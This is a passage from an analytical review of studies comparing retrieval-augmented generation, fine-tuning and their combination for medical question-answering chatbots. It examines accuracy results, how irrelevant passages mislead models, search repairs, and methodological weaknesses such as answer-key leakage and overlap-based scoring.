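Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested the models on 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which an LLM judge had decided that every search method's results contained enough information to answer. With keyword search, Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 41% to 66% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 41% to 58%. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size as the larger Llama, fell from 38% to 35%. The passages were equally good for both model families, so the difference came from how the models used them, though the researchers acknowledge that they did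 not measure this directly. With only 100 questions, Qwen's three-point drop means little, but the larger Llama's 25-point gain is harder to dismiss.

A very small model can get many answers wrong even when the retrieved text is relevant. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist checked the retrieved material for each of 104 questions and found it relevant for 48. On those 48, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, still gave 27 wrong answers, compared with two for OpenAI's o3. This is a serious problem for any plan to run retrieval with a model small enough for a phone.

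Earlier medical training does not reliably predict how well a model will use retrieved passages. In *MRAG* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, the medically trained Meditron did better than Qwen2.5-72B on exam questions without retrieval, but Qwen moved ahead on all three groups of tasks once both had retrieved documents. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (Sultana, Moosa and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for two smaller models, with the medical model gaining five points from retrieval and the general one less than three.

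### An irrelevant passage misleads the model

In the Kim study, more than half of the retrieved passages that Llama and GPT-4o cited were irrelevant. Llama's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, whose rates were 97.1% and 95.2%.

Two of the errors show how retrieved text can make an answer worse. GPT-4o told a patient that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that gave people 400 mg to measure how the body absorbs the drug and did not assess whether the dose was safe. When another patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. A corpus of clinical guidelines would make the second error unlikely, but the first could happen with any corpus that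 mentions doses for more than one purpose.

Overall, the share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it. An answer fails this measure if it contains a single false statement, and the share of individual statements that were factual fell by only 1.6 points. The six-point drop amounts to 12 of 200 answers, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual, so its exact size is uncertain. Llama's share of error-free answers fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Neither model's answers became more accurate or complete with retrieval from a large medical library.

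Large amounts of irrelevant text can do far more damage. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues mixed 20 unrelated documents with the useful ones, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 66% to 26%, below what random guessing among yes, no and maybe would be expected to achieve. Few systems would retrieve 20 unrelated documents, but the result is a good reason to give a model three passages instead of thirty unless they have been checked for relevance.

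Retrieval can make an answer easier to check but less accurate, and the citations may be unreliable. About a third of Llama's references in the Kim study did not come from the retrieved passages. The researchers looked up a subset of these and could not confirm the existence of 77% of them. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, an earlier study of 100 patient questions about eye health, found that health professionals rated answers with retrieval as better supported by evidence than answers without it (2.48 against 1.86), but less accurate (3.23 against 3.52).

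### Better searches and the limits of strong models

Kim and colleagues tried one fix for missed passages and another for irrelevant ones. To find more of the right passages, they had the model answer the question from memory, then searched with that draft instead of the original question. A draft answer to the midwife's question would probably mention respiratory rate, knee reflexes and urine output, the words a guideline uses, so the search can find the right page even if the draft gives the wrong threshold. But a draft can also direct the search to the wrong material. In one children's case, the model's draft favoured parvovirus, the search returned material on parvovirus, and the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, never appeared.

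A copy of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for the task, filtered out irrelevant passages. Given a question and a passage, it answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the passage contained supporting evidence. It checked the top 256 passages and sent the best of those it accepted to the answering model. If it accepted none, the answering model responded without retrieved text.

They tested both repairs together on 2,374 exam-style questions that they had not used to build them:

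| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
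| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Ordinary retrieval lowered the scores of six of the nine models. Retrieval with the repairs scored higher than ordinary retrieval every time, but the two strongest models still did best with no retrieval. On 1,278 published clinical cases, GPT-5.4 lost five points with ordinary retrieval and one point with the repairs. Llama-3.1-8B gained five points with the repairs.

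Strong models need not be any more gullible for this to happen. Suppose retrieval corrects a share $f$ of the answers a model would have got wrong and spoils a share $h$ of those it would have got right. If its accuracy without retrieval is $a$, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)f - ah$$

With $f$ at 10% and $h$ at 5%, a model that starts at 53.9% gains 1.9 points and one that starts at 82.5% loses 2.4. The measured changes were a gain of 2.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and a loss of 2.6 for GPT-5.4. The two rates are illustrative and real models will differ, but the arithmetic explains most of the pattern. A strong model has few wrong answers for retrieval to correct and many right ones for it to spoil. Models have improved since GPT-5.4, so retrieval probably helps even less on questions like these now.

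Results were better on a task closer to clinical work. Kim and colleagues gave the Llama models 2,019 real dermatology consultation notes without the diagnosis and asked for a ranked list of possibilities. For the 8-billion-weight model, ordinary retrieval raised the share of cases in which it ranked a documented diagnosis first by 8.2 percentage points, and repaired retrieval raised it by 10.5. But dermatologists who reviewed 40 of the cases found that the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of them under every method, including no retrieval. Even after the repairs, experts judged 36% of the cited passages irrelevant in a sample of the published cases.

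### Studies that found larger gains

A meta-analysis cited in *RAG-X* (2026) found an odds ratio of 1.35 for retrieval. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly without retrieval, this would raise the odds of a correct answer from 1.5 to about 2.0, and accuracy to about 67%. That gain is larger than Kim and colleagues or Nourbakhsh and colleagues found for most models, and the details of the studies that reported larger gains help explain why.

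Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025), in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a Swedish doctors' exam from 52.15% to 65.57% by adding retrieval. They warn that they knew what the exam asked and could choose sources to match. The two scores also seem to come from different sets of questions, since 52.15% is 279 out of 535 and 65.57% is 320 out of 488. Even if the model had got all 47 missing questions wrong, it would have scored about 60% with retrieval, so retrieval probably did help. But several models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, scored above 80% on the same exam without retrieval, so a team using Gemini 2.5 Flash would have gained more by switching to one of them than by adding retrieval.

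The radiology study is stronger evidence. Wind and colleagues tested 25 models on 104 questions. On average, the models answered 67% correctly alone, 69% with an ordinary single search and 75% with a longer process. The gain from the single search was statistically significant but small. In the longer process, one model reduced the question to its main clinical concepts. Separate modules then searched Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed radiology reference site, for evidence on each answer option, rewriting their searches when necessary. GPT-4o-mini helped write a report of the evidence for and against each option, which the model under test read before answering.

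The gains were largest for small and mid-sized models. Ministral-8B rose from 47% to 66% and Mistral Large from 72% to 81%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 82% to 80%. GPT-5's rise from 82% to 88% was not statistically significant. On the 48 questions with relevant material, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. Judging by the published averages, it also rose by about four points on the other 56, where the radiologist had found something incorrect or off-topic.

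So some of the benefit probably came from the process, which searched for each answer option in turn and gave a small model an analysis that a more capable model had helped to write. A midwife's question comes without answer options. A chatbot could draft several answers and search for each, but the study did not test that.

Sultana and colleagues tested a medical model with eight billion weights on MedQA. It scored 55.5% alone and 60.5% with its best retrieval set-up, which rewrote each question as a short list of medical terms and used another model to reorder the results. Asking the model to reason step by step, with no retrieval, gave 59.7%. When a study adds retrieval and extra reasoning together, gains from the reasoning can easily be mistaken for gains from the passages. In early trials, splitting the textbooks into fixed-length passages did no better than using no retrieval, while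 splitting them by section and sentence improved the scores.

### Exam questions and local protocols

Most of these experiments used questions whose answers appear in many textbooks and websites, and searched corpora that models have largely seen in training. They therefore show whether retrieval helps with familiar material. A clinic wants to know whether a chatbot will follow the clinic's protocol, which the model may never have seen. Kim and colleagues note this limit in their own results, saying that public benchmarks rarely cover recent guidelines, institutional protocols or patient records. According to *Healthier LLMs* (2026), most medical benchmarks also omit public health guidance. A newer benchmark, PubHealthBench, partly fills this gap with nearly 8,000 questions from official UK documents.

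Models are much less accurate on local guidance. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B scored 27.9% on questions drawn from Brazil's official clinical guidelines. A low $a$ in the formula above leaves many wrong answers to correct, and a passage that states the answer outright should raise $f$. If retrieval corrected half of the model's wrong answers and made 5% of its right ones wrong, its accuracy would rise by about 35 points.

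Retrieval does produce gains that large when a specific document contains the answer. *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (2025) describes a system that reads a patient's case and picks the scan the American College of Radiology recommends. GPT-4.1 scored an F1 of 0.88 with the guidelines and 0.49 without them. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) cites an earlier system for hepatitis C guidelines that raised accuracy from 43% to 99%. The same pattern appears within broader benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), the older Llama 2 gained about 20 points on two sets of research questions whose source literature was in the corpus. In the study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, the only set of written answers that clearly improved also had its source literature in the corpus.

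These tests favour retrieval, however, because their questions come from documents in the corpus, so a matching passage always exists. Real users ask about things the guideline omits, combine two problems in one message, or describe a symptom without knowing which guideline applies. A clinic can expect a gain between the 40 points of the guideline studies and the zero of the exam studies, and closer to the guideline studies if its protocols differ from common practice. Similarly, the *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) reports that retrieval helped most with rare topics, revised doses and recently changed contraindications, but gives no figures for this.

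Local protocols may also require the model to set aside a figure it learned in training, which exams rarely test. A strong model's reliance on its training helps when a retrieved passage is irrelevant, but it could hurt here. None of these studies measured how often a model follows a correct local rule that contradicts its training, so a team has to test that itself, using questions whose local and common answers differ.

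Exam results are an equally poor guide to choosing a corpus. Stepanyan and McDermott found that textbooks were the best single source for exam-style questions, while Wikipedia did better on some conversational ones. Kim and colleagues found that searching only textbooks, guidelines and a clinical reference work lowered accuracy on the published cases, and that only the full mixture of sources helped with every type of question. Those cases mostly require a diagnosis or a next step for an unusual patient. If the question is when to withhold magnesium sulfate under one hospital's rules, searching millions of research abstracts would mainly add other hospitals' thresholds.

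### Using a few labels to improve the search

A team with some expert time can use it to train a filter that removes irrelevant passages from the search results, instead of fine-tuning the chatbot. Experts then only need to mark each passage as relevant or not, rather than provide whole answers. The filter's mistakes are limited to keeping a bad passage or removing a good one, whereas a mistake in training the chatbot can affect everything it writes afterwards. Judging relevance is also more a behaviour than a body of facts, so it suits fine-tuning with little data.

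Kim and colleagues trained their filter, a small model, on 3,200 labelled passages, 16 for each of 200 questions. Training took three epochs on a single graphics processor and raised the filter's F1 score against the experts' judgements from 0.52 to 0.62. GPT-4o, a much larger model trained on none of these labels, scored 0.44.

The 3,200 labels took 30,784 judgements because the students compared each passage with every must-have statement, and those statements came from answers that experts had already written. A health team could instead ask a nurse whether each passage would help answer the query, which is a simpler task but would produce rougher labels. It could also start from the published filter and labels, though these reflect US exams and online consultations in English.

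A team should try rewriting the search query before labelling anything, because rewriting needs no labels. On the exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.8 points higher with rewriting alone than it did without retrieval, 3.9 points higher with the filter alone, and 6.6 points higher with both. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gain was 2.4 points with rewriting alone and 2.6 with both, so the case for a filter is stronger with a small model.

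Another option is to train the embedding model, so that questions land closer to the passages that answer them. This takes pairs of questions and passages, and a language model can write the questions. Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, did this with 400,000 documents from a German hospital. They cut the documents into short passages, had a model write five questions about each, and kept 11 million pairs after some simple automatic checks. They trained on four-fifths of these in batches of 1,024 pairs. For each question $q_i$, the loss rewards a high similarity to its own passage $p_i$ and low similarity to the other passages in the batch:

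$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q_i,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(q_i,p_j)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. In the invented magnesium sulfate example, vector search scored the right passage 0.80, the preparation instructions 0.50 and the opioid passage 0.85. With $\tau$ at 0.05, the right passage gets 27% of the total and the loss is 1.31. If training raises the right passage's score to 0.85 and lowers the opioid passage's to 0.70, the right passage's share rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05.

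The training nearly doubled the hospital's search score, from 0.14 to 0.27 on a scale where 1 means that every relevant passage comes first, but the answers barely changed. Their BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with a reference, rose from 0.756 to 0.769 when the system searched all the test patients' records, and from 0.778 to 0.781 when it searched one patient's. The search test may also overstate the trained model's performance, because the same language model wrote the questions for training and testing. A physician who checked 200 of the training pairs found that 76% were correct. In another 18%, the passage did not contain the answer to the question paired with it.

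Arzideh and colleagues trained for about eight days on a high-end graphics processor, but the benefit almost disappeared when the search covered a single patient's records instead of the whole hospital's. A clinic with a few dozen guidelines also has little text to search, so its staff would probably do better to collect the questions for which the search fails and add the users' words to the headings of the passages it should have found.

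## Which method does better in direct comparisons?

Neither fine-tuning nor retrieval wins consistently in direct comparisons. In the test closest to a health team's situation when labels are scarce, fine-tuning on 450 expert answers and retrieval from 360 pages of patient guidance did about equally well. Retrieval won easily when the questions came from the documents it searched, but a ready-made medical model beat it on exam questions. Most of these tests gave one method an advantage it would not have in a clinic.

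### Training on documents or retrieving from them

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) reported an early result in favour of retrieval. The researchers tested three open models, each with seven billion weights, on multiple-choice questions about anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory. One version of each model retrieved up to five passages from a set of Wikipedia articles, and another was trained on the same articles.

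Mistral-7B answered 55.6% of the anatomy questions correctly on its own, 57.0% after training on the articles and 68.1% with retrieval. Across all the subjects, models and prompt formats, retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons.

The gap was far wider on facts too recent to be in the models' training data. The researchers had GPT-4 write 910 questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after that data ended. They also tried adding ten paraphrases of each passage to the training text.

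| Version | Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B | Orca2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Trained on articles | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Trained on articles and paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Trained on articles, with retrieval | 81.0% | 32.6% | 82.0% |
| Trained on articles and paraphrases, with retrieval | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

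After training on the articles alone, Llama2 scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases for all three models, but even with ten, training was far less accurate than retrieval.

The models learned to predict the next token of the articles, with no questions or expert answers, so this was not supervised fine-tuning. The result is good evidence against training a model on guidelines and expecting it to answer questions about them, which a team with documents but no labels might try. It doesn't show how well training on expert answers works.

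The test also favoured retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each news question from a passage in the corpus, so a matching passage always existed. On the academic subjects, the published retrieval scores are the best from trials with one to five passages. Orca2 scored 58.5% to 63.7% on anatomy, depending on the number of passages, and 60.7% with none. The researchers found no reliable way to predict the best number. A clinic has to choose a number before anyone uses its chatbot, so its gain will probably be somewhat smaller than the published one.

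### Expert answers or patient guidance

In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to the choice a clinic faces. The team, based mainly at the Mayo Clinic in Florida, used the kind of questions patients ask after surgery to compare four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model: one with no adaptation, one with fine-tuning, one with retrieval and one with both.

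A surgeon and a clinician-researcher wrote 600 question-and-answer pairs for fine-tuning, based on public discharge instructions and patient education materials. The team trained the model on 450 pairs and used the other 150 to choose settings. They froze the original weights and trained small added modules, much as LoRA does. Performance on the 150 pairs improved up to 20 epochs and then levelled off. A full run took 30 to 45 minutes.

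For retrieval, they collected about 360 pages of guidance from sources such as Britain's National Health Service and academic medical centres. They split it into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, scored each one 60% on keyword overlap and 40% on embedding similarity, and gave the model the top 20. Retrieving 10 passages occasionally missed relevant instructions, while retrieving 30 sometimes added redundant or conflicting ones to the prompt.

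Twenty passages of that length come to about 41,000 tokens. If a page holds around 500 words, each prompt contained roughly a sixth of the corpus. The search therefore didn't need to be very precise, but it would with a larger corpus or a model that accepts only short prompts.

The test had 100 routine questions, 20 emergencies and 30 questions unrelated to surgery, which the model was supposed to decline. Three clinical experts graded the answers without knowing which version produced them, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it.

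| Version | Surgical questions correct (of 120) | Unrelated questions declined (of 30) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 102 (85.0%) | 0 | 562 words |
| Fine-tuning | 109 (90.8%) | 30 | 105 words |
| Retrieval | 110 (91.7%) | 27 | 113 words |
| Both | 116 (96.7%) | 30 | 145 words |

The scores for fine-tuning and retrieval differed by one question on a test of 120 surgical questions. Only the model that used both methods did significantly better than the unadapted model, and its lead over either method alone was not significant. A test of this size could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

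The published odds ratios can also be used to work out how many errors each method corrected and how many it introduced. The unadapted model got 18 surgical questions wrong. Fine-tuning and retrieval each corrected 16 of those errors, but fine-tuning introduced nine new ones and retrieval introduced eight. The combined version corrected 17 and introduced only three. It also correctly answered every question that retrieval alone had, plus six more. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval therefore helped mostly by preventing new errors.

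### How far to trust the surgical result

The unadapted model received only the patient's question, while the other three versions also had instructions for handling emergencies and declining unrelated questions. The unadapted model's score of 0 out of 30 on unrelated questions therefore mostly reflects the missing instructions. The paper's overall accuracy figures, 68% without adaptation and 91% to 97% with it, include those 30 questions. On the surgical questions alone, the gain from either method alone was six or seven points. Better instructions might have produced some of that gain too, since rewriting the Zanzibar assistant's instructions was enough to change its behaviour dramatically.

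The 50 emergency and unrelated questions also appeared word for word in the set of 150 pairs used to choose settings. The published figure for clinical accuracy combines the 20 emergency questions with the routine ones. Some of the apparent gain in medical knowledge may therefore come from the chatbot following a scripted instruction to recommend urgent care.

A subtler problem is that the training answers, the corpus and the reference answers all came from the same source materials, so retrieval could nearly always find a passage that agreed with the reference answer, and the fine-tuning answers drew on the same advice. The researchers found no routine test question copied from the training set, but some were close paraphrases. Real patients would ask about things that neither the leaflets nor the training answers covered.

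Answer length may also have affected the grading. A 562-word answer has more room for a mistake than a 105-word one, and the difference would have made the unadapted model easy to recognise. Prabha and colleagues acknowledge the missing instructions, the repeated safety questions, the close paraphrases and the clue from answer length. They deliberately used the same sources throughout to keep the clinical content consistent. They also checked the 93 questions on which all three graders agreed about every version. Fine-tuning got 89 of these right, retrieval 88 and the combination 91, so most of the combination's advantage came from questions on which the graders disagreed.

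Comparing fine-tuning with retrieval is fairer than comparing either with the unadapted model, because both had safety instructions. The result is encouraging for retrieval when a team has few labels, since collecting public documents gave about the same accuracy as writing 450 training answers. Retrieval still required some expert work, because Prabha and colleagues used expert ratings to choose the number of passages and the search weighting, but a team could do that with far fewer questions.

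The result is less encouraging for a team hoping to teach a model an unusual protocol. Gemini already answered 85% of the surgical questions correctly, so the training answers probably contained few facts that it lacked. A few hundred examples can help a model select and state familiar advice, and fine-tuning may have done that here without teaching Gemini much medicine.

Fine-tuning and retrieval, used separately, each made the answers to routine questions harder to read. The unadapted model wrote at a US school grade level of 10.5, compared with 11.5 after fine-tuning, 12.2 with retrieval and 10.5 with both. All of these are above the level of six to eight that American health bodies recommend for patients. Fine-tuning will teach a model plain language only if the experts write the training answers that way.

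### A ready-made medical model or retrieval

A health team can also download a model already trained on medical material. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared this option with retrieval, using two models small enough to run on local hardware. Gemma 3 4B is a general Google model with four billion weights, and MedGemma 4B is Google's medical version of it. Each model answered 1,273 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, with and without retrieval.

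| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Switching to MedGemma raised accuracy by a statistically significant 6.8 points. Retrieval made no significant difference to either model. Buskila concludes that, for models of this size on this exam, medical knowledge helps more in the weights than in the prompt.

Google fine-tuned Gemma 3 on medical text and images at a scale no clinic could match. In *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the resulting model scores higher than the general model of the same size on every text-only medical test. This is a reason to try a ready-made medical model, which requires no labels from the clinic, but it doesn't show that training Gemma on 300 local answers would bring the same gain.

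The exam may also have suited MedGemma. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) marks a different exam set, MedXpertQA, as unlike anything in MedGemma's training, but does not mark MedQA that way. This suggests MedGemma was trained on questions similar to MedQA's, though Google says it kept the test questions themselves out of training. On MedXpertQA, the original MedGemma 4B scored 14.2%, while Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of the same size, scored 17.5%.

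Qwen3 VL 4B also beat MedGemma 4B on MedQA, by 76.8% to 64.4%. That lead is nearly twice the gain Buskila measured from medical training. A newer base model may help more than medical training on an older one, so a team choosing a small model should test recent general models alongside medical ones.

Google reports 64.4% for MedGemma 4B, 11 points higher than Buskila's figure for the same model. Buskila used a version compressed to four bits per weight and asked for the answer in a fixed machine-readable format, which may explain some of the difference. Compression may have affected the two models differently, so the 6.8-point gain is uncertain too.

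### Why retrieval did so little for the small models

Buskila's corpus consisted of explanations from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions. He left out the questions and answer options so that the search could not find an answer key. The models received up to three passages, and 96% of the searches returned at least one. This was therefore a fair test of retrieval from general medical text, but not of retrieval from a guideline that contains the answer.

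For Gemma, the passages corrected 156 wrong answers and spoiled 145 right ones. For MedGemma, they corrected 124 and spoiled 148. As a share of the answers that could change, this is very different from the surgical test:

| Test | Wrong answers corrected by retrieval | Right answers spoiled by retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 8% |
| Exam questions, Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 25% |
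| Exam questions, MedGemma 4B | 21% | 22% |

Many of the changes on the exam may have had little to do with the passages' content. A model that gets about half of its four-option questions right is guessing on many of the others, and any change to the prompt will switch some guesses from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Buskila also suggests that the exam required reasoning more than facts, that the explanations were not authoritative, that small models struggle to use several passages, and that MedGemma already knew much of the material. His experiment can't separate these causes.

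Other results suggest that the corpus and the search process were at least partly responsible. Sultana and colleagues raised a medical model's score on the same exam by five points by giving it passages from textbooks, although their model was twice the size. In the radiology study, Wind and colleagues found that four medically trained models, including MedGemma 4B, could still benefit from retrieval. Their average accuracy stayed at 67% with an ordinary search but rose to 75% with a longer process that searched for each answer option. MedGemma 4B's accuracy rose from 56% to 66%.

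Small models may need a better-organised corpus than large ones. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) describes a sleep-medicine system in which retrieval at first lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B by 7.1%. Its developers reversed the loss by splitting documents along their tables of contents and combining keyword search with vector search. Neither change requires labelled answers.

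### Thousands of training pairs and a possible answer key

In *Medical LLMs*, Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning, retrieval and a combination of the two on 75 questions. They fine-tuned five small open models with LoRA for one epoch on MedQuAD, a collection of 47,457 medical questions and answers from websites such as those of the US National Institutes of Health. Most health teams have far less labelled data than this.

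Retrieval beat fine-tuning for most models on most measures. These are the scores on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.262 | 0.418 | 0.423 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.267 | 0.366 | 0.391 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.315 | 0.386 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.313 | 0.354 | 0.351 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.276 | 0.306 | 0.302 |

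Llama did significantly better on all 14 measures with retrieval than with fine-tuning. The differences were small for Gemma and Qwen, and on one measure of whole-sentence similarity Gemma did significantly better with fine-tuning.

These results are hard to interpret because Pingua and colleagues built the retrieval corpus from the training dataset and do not describe holding any answers out of the search. If a test question came from MedQuAD, the system could retrieve its reference answer and copy it. The fine-tuned models may have seen the same answer in training, but after a single pass through 47,457 pairs they would rarely be able to reproduce it word for word. Copying raises an overlap score, so retrieval would then have had a large advantage.

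Copying a correct answer helps a patient whose question is already in the collection, so a clinic with a list of approved answers might benefit from retrieving from it. But the test can't show what would happen with a question that nobody had answered before.

These scores measure text overlap, so they can't show which answers were medically correct. The researchers also used BERTScore, which compares embeddings, but two sentences with different dose limits can have very similar embeddings. No clinician graded the answers. Patel and colleagues warn in their review against treating text similarity as a measure of clinical correctness.

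The fine-tuning may have been weak. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so training on MedQuAD should lower it for similar medical text, but the reported perplexity of Mistral and Qwen rose after training. The researchers acknowledge that one epoch of training may not have been enough. They also did not test the models without fine-tuning or retrieval, so the scores don't show whether fine-tuning improved the answers or made them worse.

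In *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems*, Hassan, Karim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, with 13 billion weights, and Falcon, with 40 billion, on about 15,000 question-and-answer pairs. They used two tests, PubMedQA, which asks about research findings, and MedMCQA. They included unadapted models but not retrieval without fine-tuning, so their results cannot show which of the two methods does better.

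| Model and test | No adaptation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, PubMedQA | 55.4% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Llama 2, MedMCQA | 47.2% | 56.8% | 64.3% |
| Falcon, PubMedQA | 52.1% | 61.2% | 68.9% |
| Falcon, MedMCQA | 44.8% | 53.5% | 61.7% |

Fine-tuning added about nine points and retrieval about eight more. Two medical professionals also checked 100 answers and found factual errors in 35% without retrieval and 14% with it. This is better evidence than an overlap score because people judged the facts. The remaining errors included misread statistics, findings applied to the wrong patients and outdated information from older documents. Only 42% of the answers clearly identified a source.

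But some test answers may have been available to retrieve. The corpus contained PubMed abstracts, which are also the source of PubMedQA's questions, and Hassan and colleagues report no check for overlap. Both the corpus and the training set also contained medical FAQs. The fine-tuned models were at a disadvantage when they worked without retrieval, because every training example had included retrieved passages.

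### Combining fine-tuning and retrieval

The simplest way to combine the methods is to fine-tune a model on questions and answers, then add passages to the prompt when people use it. Prabha and colleagues and Pingua and colleagues did this. Hassan and colleagues instead put the passages into the training examples, so that the loss became

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x, p_1, \ldots, p_k, y_{<t})$$

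This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss with the retrieved passages $p_1$ to $p_k$ added to the question $x$. For the midwife's question, the training program would run the search, place the WHO passage in the prompt, probably with some less useful ones, and train the model on the clinician's answer. Since the 16 already appears in a passage, the model has less need to memorise it and can lower its loss by learning to find and copy the right figure. That skill can carry over to other questions.

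Fine-tuning a model on examples that contain no passages may make it worse at using retrieval later. In the academic subjects that Ovadia and colleagues tested, retrieval with a fine-tuned model beat retrieval with the original model in eight of 30 comparisons, tied in five and lost in 17. On the news questions, Llama2 with retrieval scored 58.5% before training on the articles and 32.6% after it. The training had made the model much worse at using a passage that contained the answer.

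Training on answers instead of raw text seems to do less damage, but it does not always improve results. In the MedQuAD test, fine-tuning before retrieval improved Phi's scores significantly on four of 14 measures, made Mistral's significantly worse on three and made no significant difference to Llama's. In the surgical test, fine-tuning first produced six more correct answers out of 120.

Two reviews are more positive about combined systems than these direct comparisons justify. In *Integrating Fine-Tuning and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Healthcare AI Systems*, Collaco, Srinivasagam and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven studies and concluded that the combination consistently outperformed either method alone. But in one of the seven, the MedQuAD study, retrieval alone had a higher BLEU score than the combination for four of the five models. Another was *Systematic Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented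 Generation-Based LLMs for Medical Chatbot Applications*, an early experiment in which Bora and Cuayáhuitl (2024) tested small open models that are now well out of date and concluded that both methods were crucial.

Patel and colleagues reviewed 35 studies and found the best results for complex clinical tasks among 11 systems that combined fine-tuning with retrieval. Many of these systems also used structured prompts or image analysis, so the gains may not have come from fine-tuning and retrieval. One system for recognising strokes was correct in 99.0% of cases from its original setting but only 79.1% in one outside group. The reviewers rated 25 of the 35 studies at high risk of bias and one at low risk.

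A team that already has a working retrieval system should therefore treat fine-tuning as an experiment. If it has enough expert answers to try, it should include retrieved passages in the training examples, then compare the fine-tuned model with the original, using the same search and instructions for both. Without these steps, it might pay for training that makes its retrieval system worse.

### Why the studies disagree

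| Study | Labels or training data | Corpus | Model | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Wikipedia text, no labels | The same Wikipedia text | Mistral-7B, one of three models | 910 news questions | 48.1% alone, 50.4% trained, 87.5% retrieval, 81.0% both |
| Prabha and colleagues | 450 expert pairs, plus 150 for settings | 360 pages of patient guidance | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 120 surgical questions | 85.0% alone, 90.8% fine-tuned, 91.7% retrieval, 96.7% both |
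| Buskila | Google's medical training, no local labels | Explanations of exam answers | Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B | 1,273 exam questions | 46.4% general, 53.3% medical, 47.3% general with retrieval, 51.4% both |
| Pingua and colleagues | 47,457 pairs | The training dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, one of five models | 75 questions, scored by word overlap | 0.262 fine-tuned, 0.418 retrieval, 0.423 both |
| Hassan and colleagues | About 15,000 pairs with passages | Abstracts, guidelines and FAQs | Llama 2 13B, one of two models | PubMedQA | 55.4% alone, 64.3% fine-tuned, 71.8% both |

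Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers meant different things by fine-tuning. Training on raw articles, training on 450 expert answers and training on Google's medical data are so different that results for one are weak evidence about the others. Only the surgical study used a number of labels that a small health team might realistically produce.

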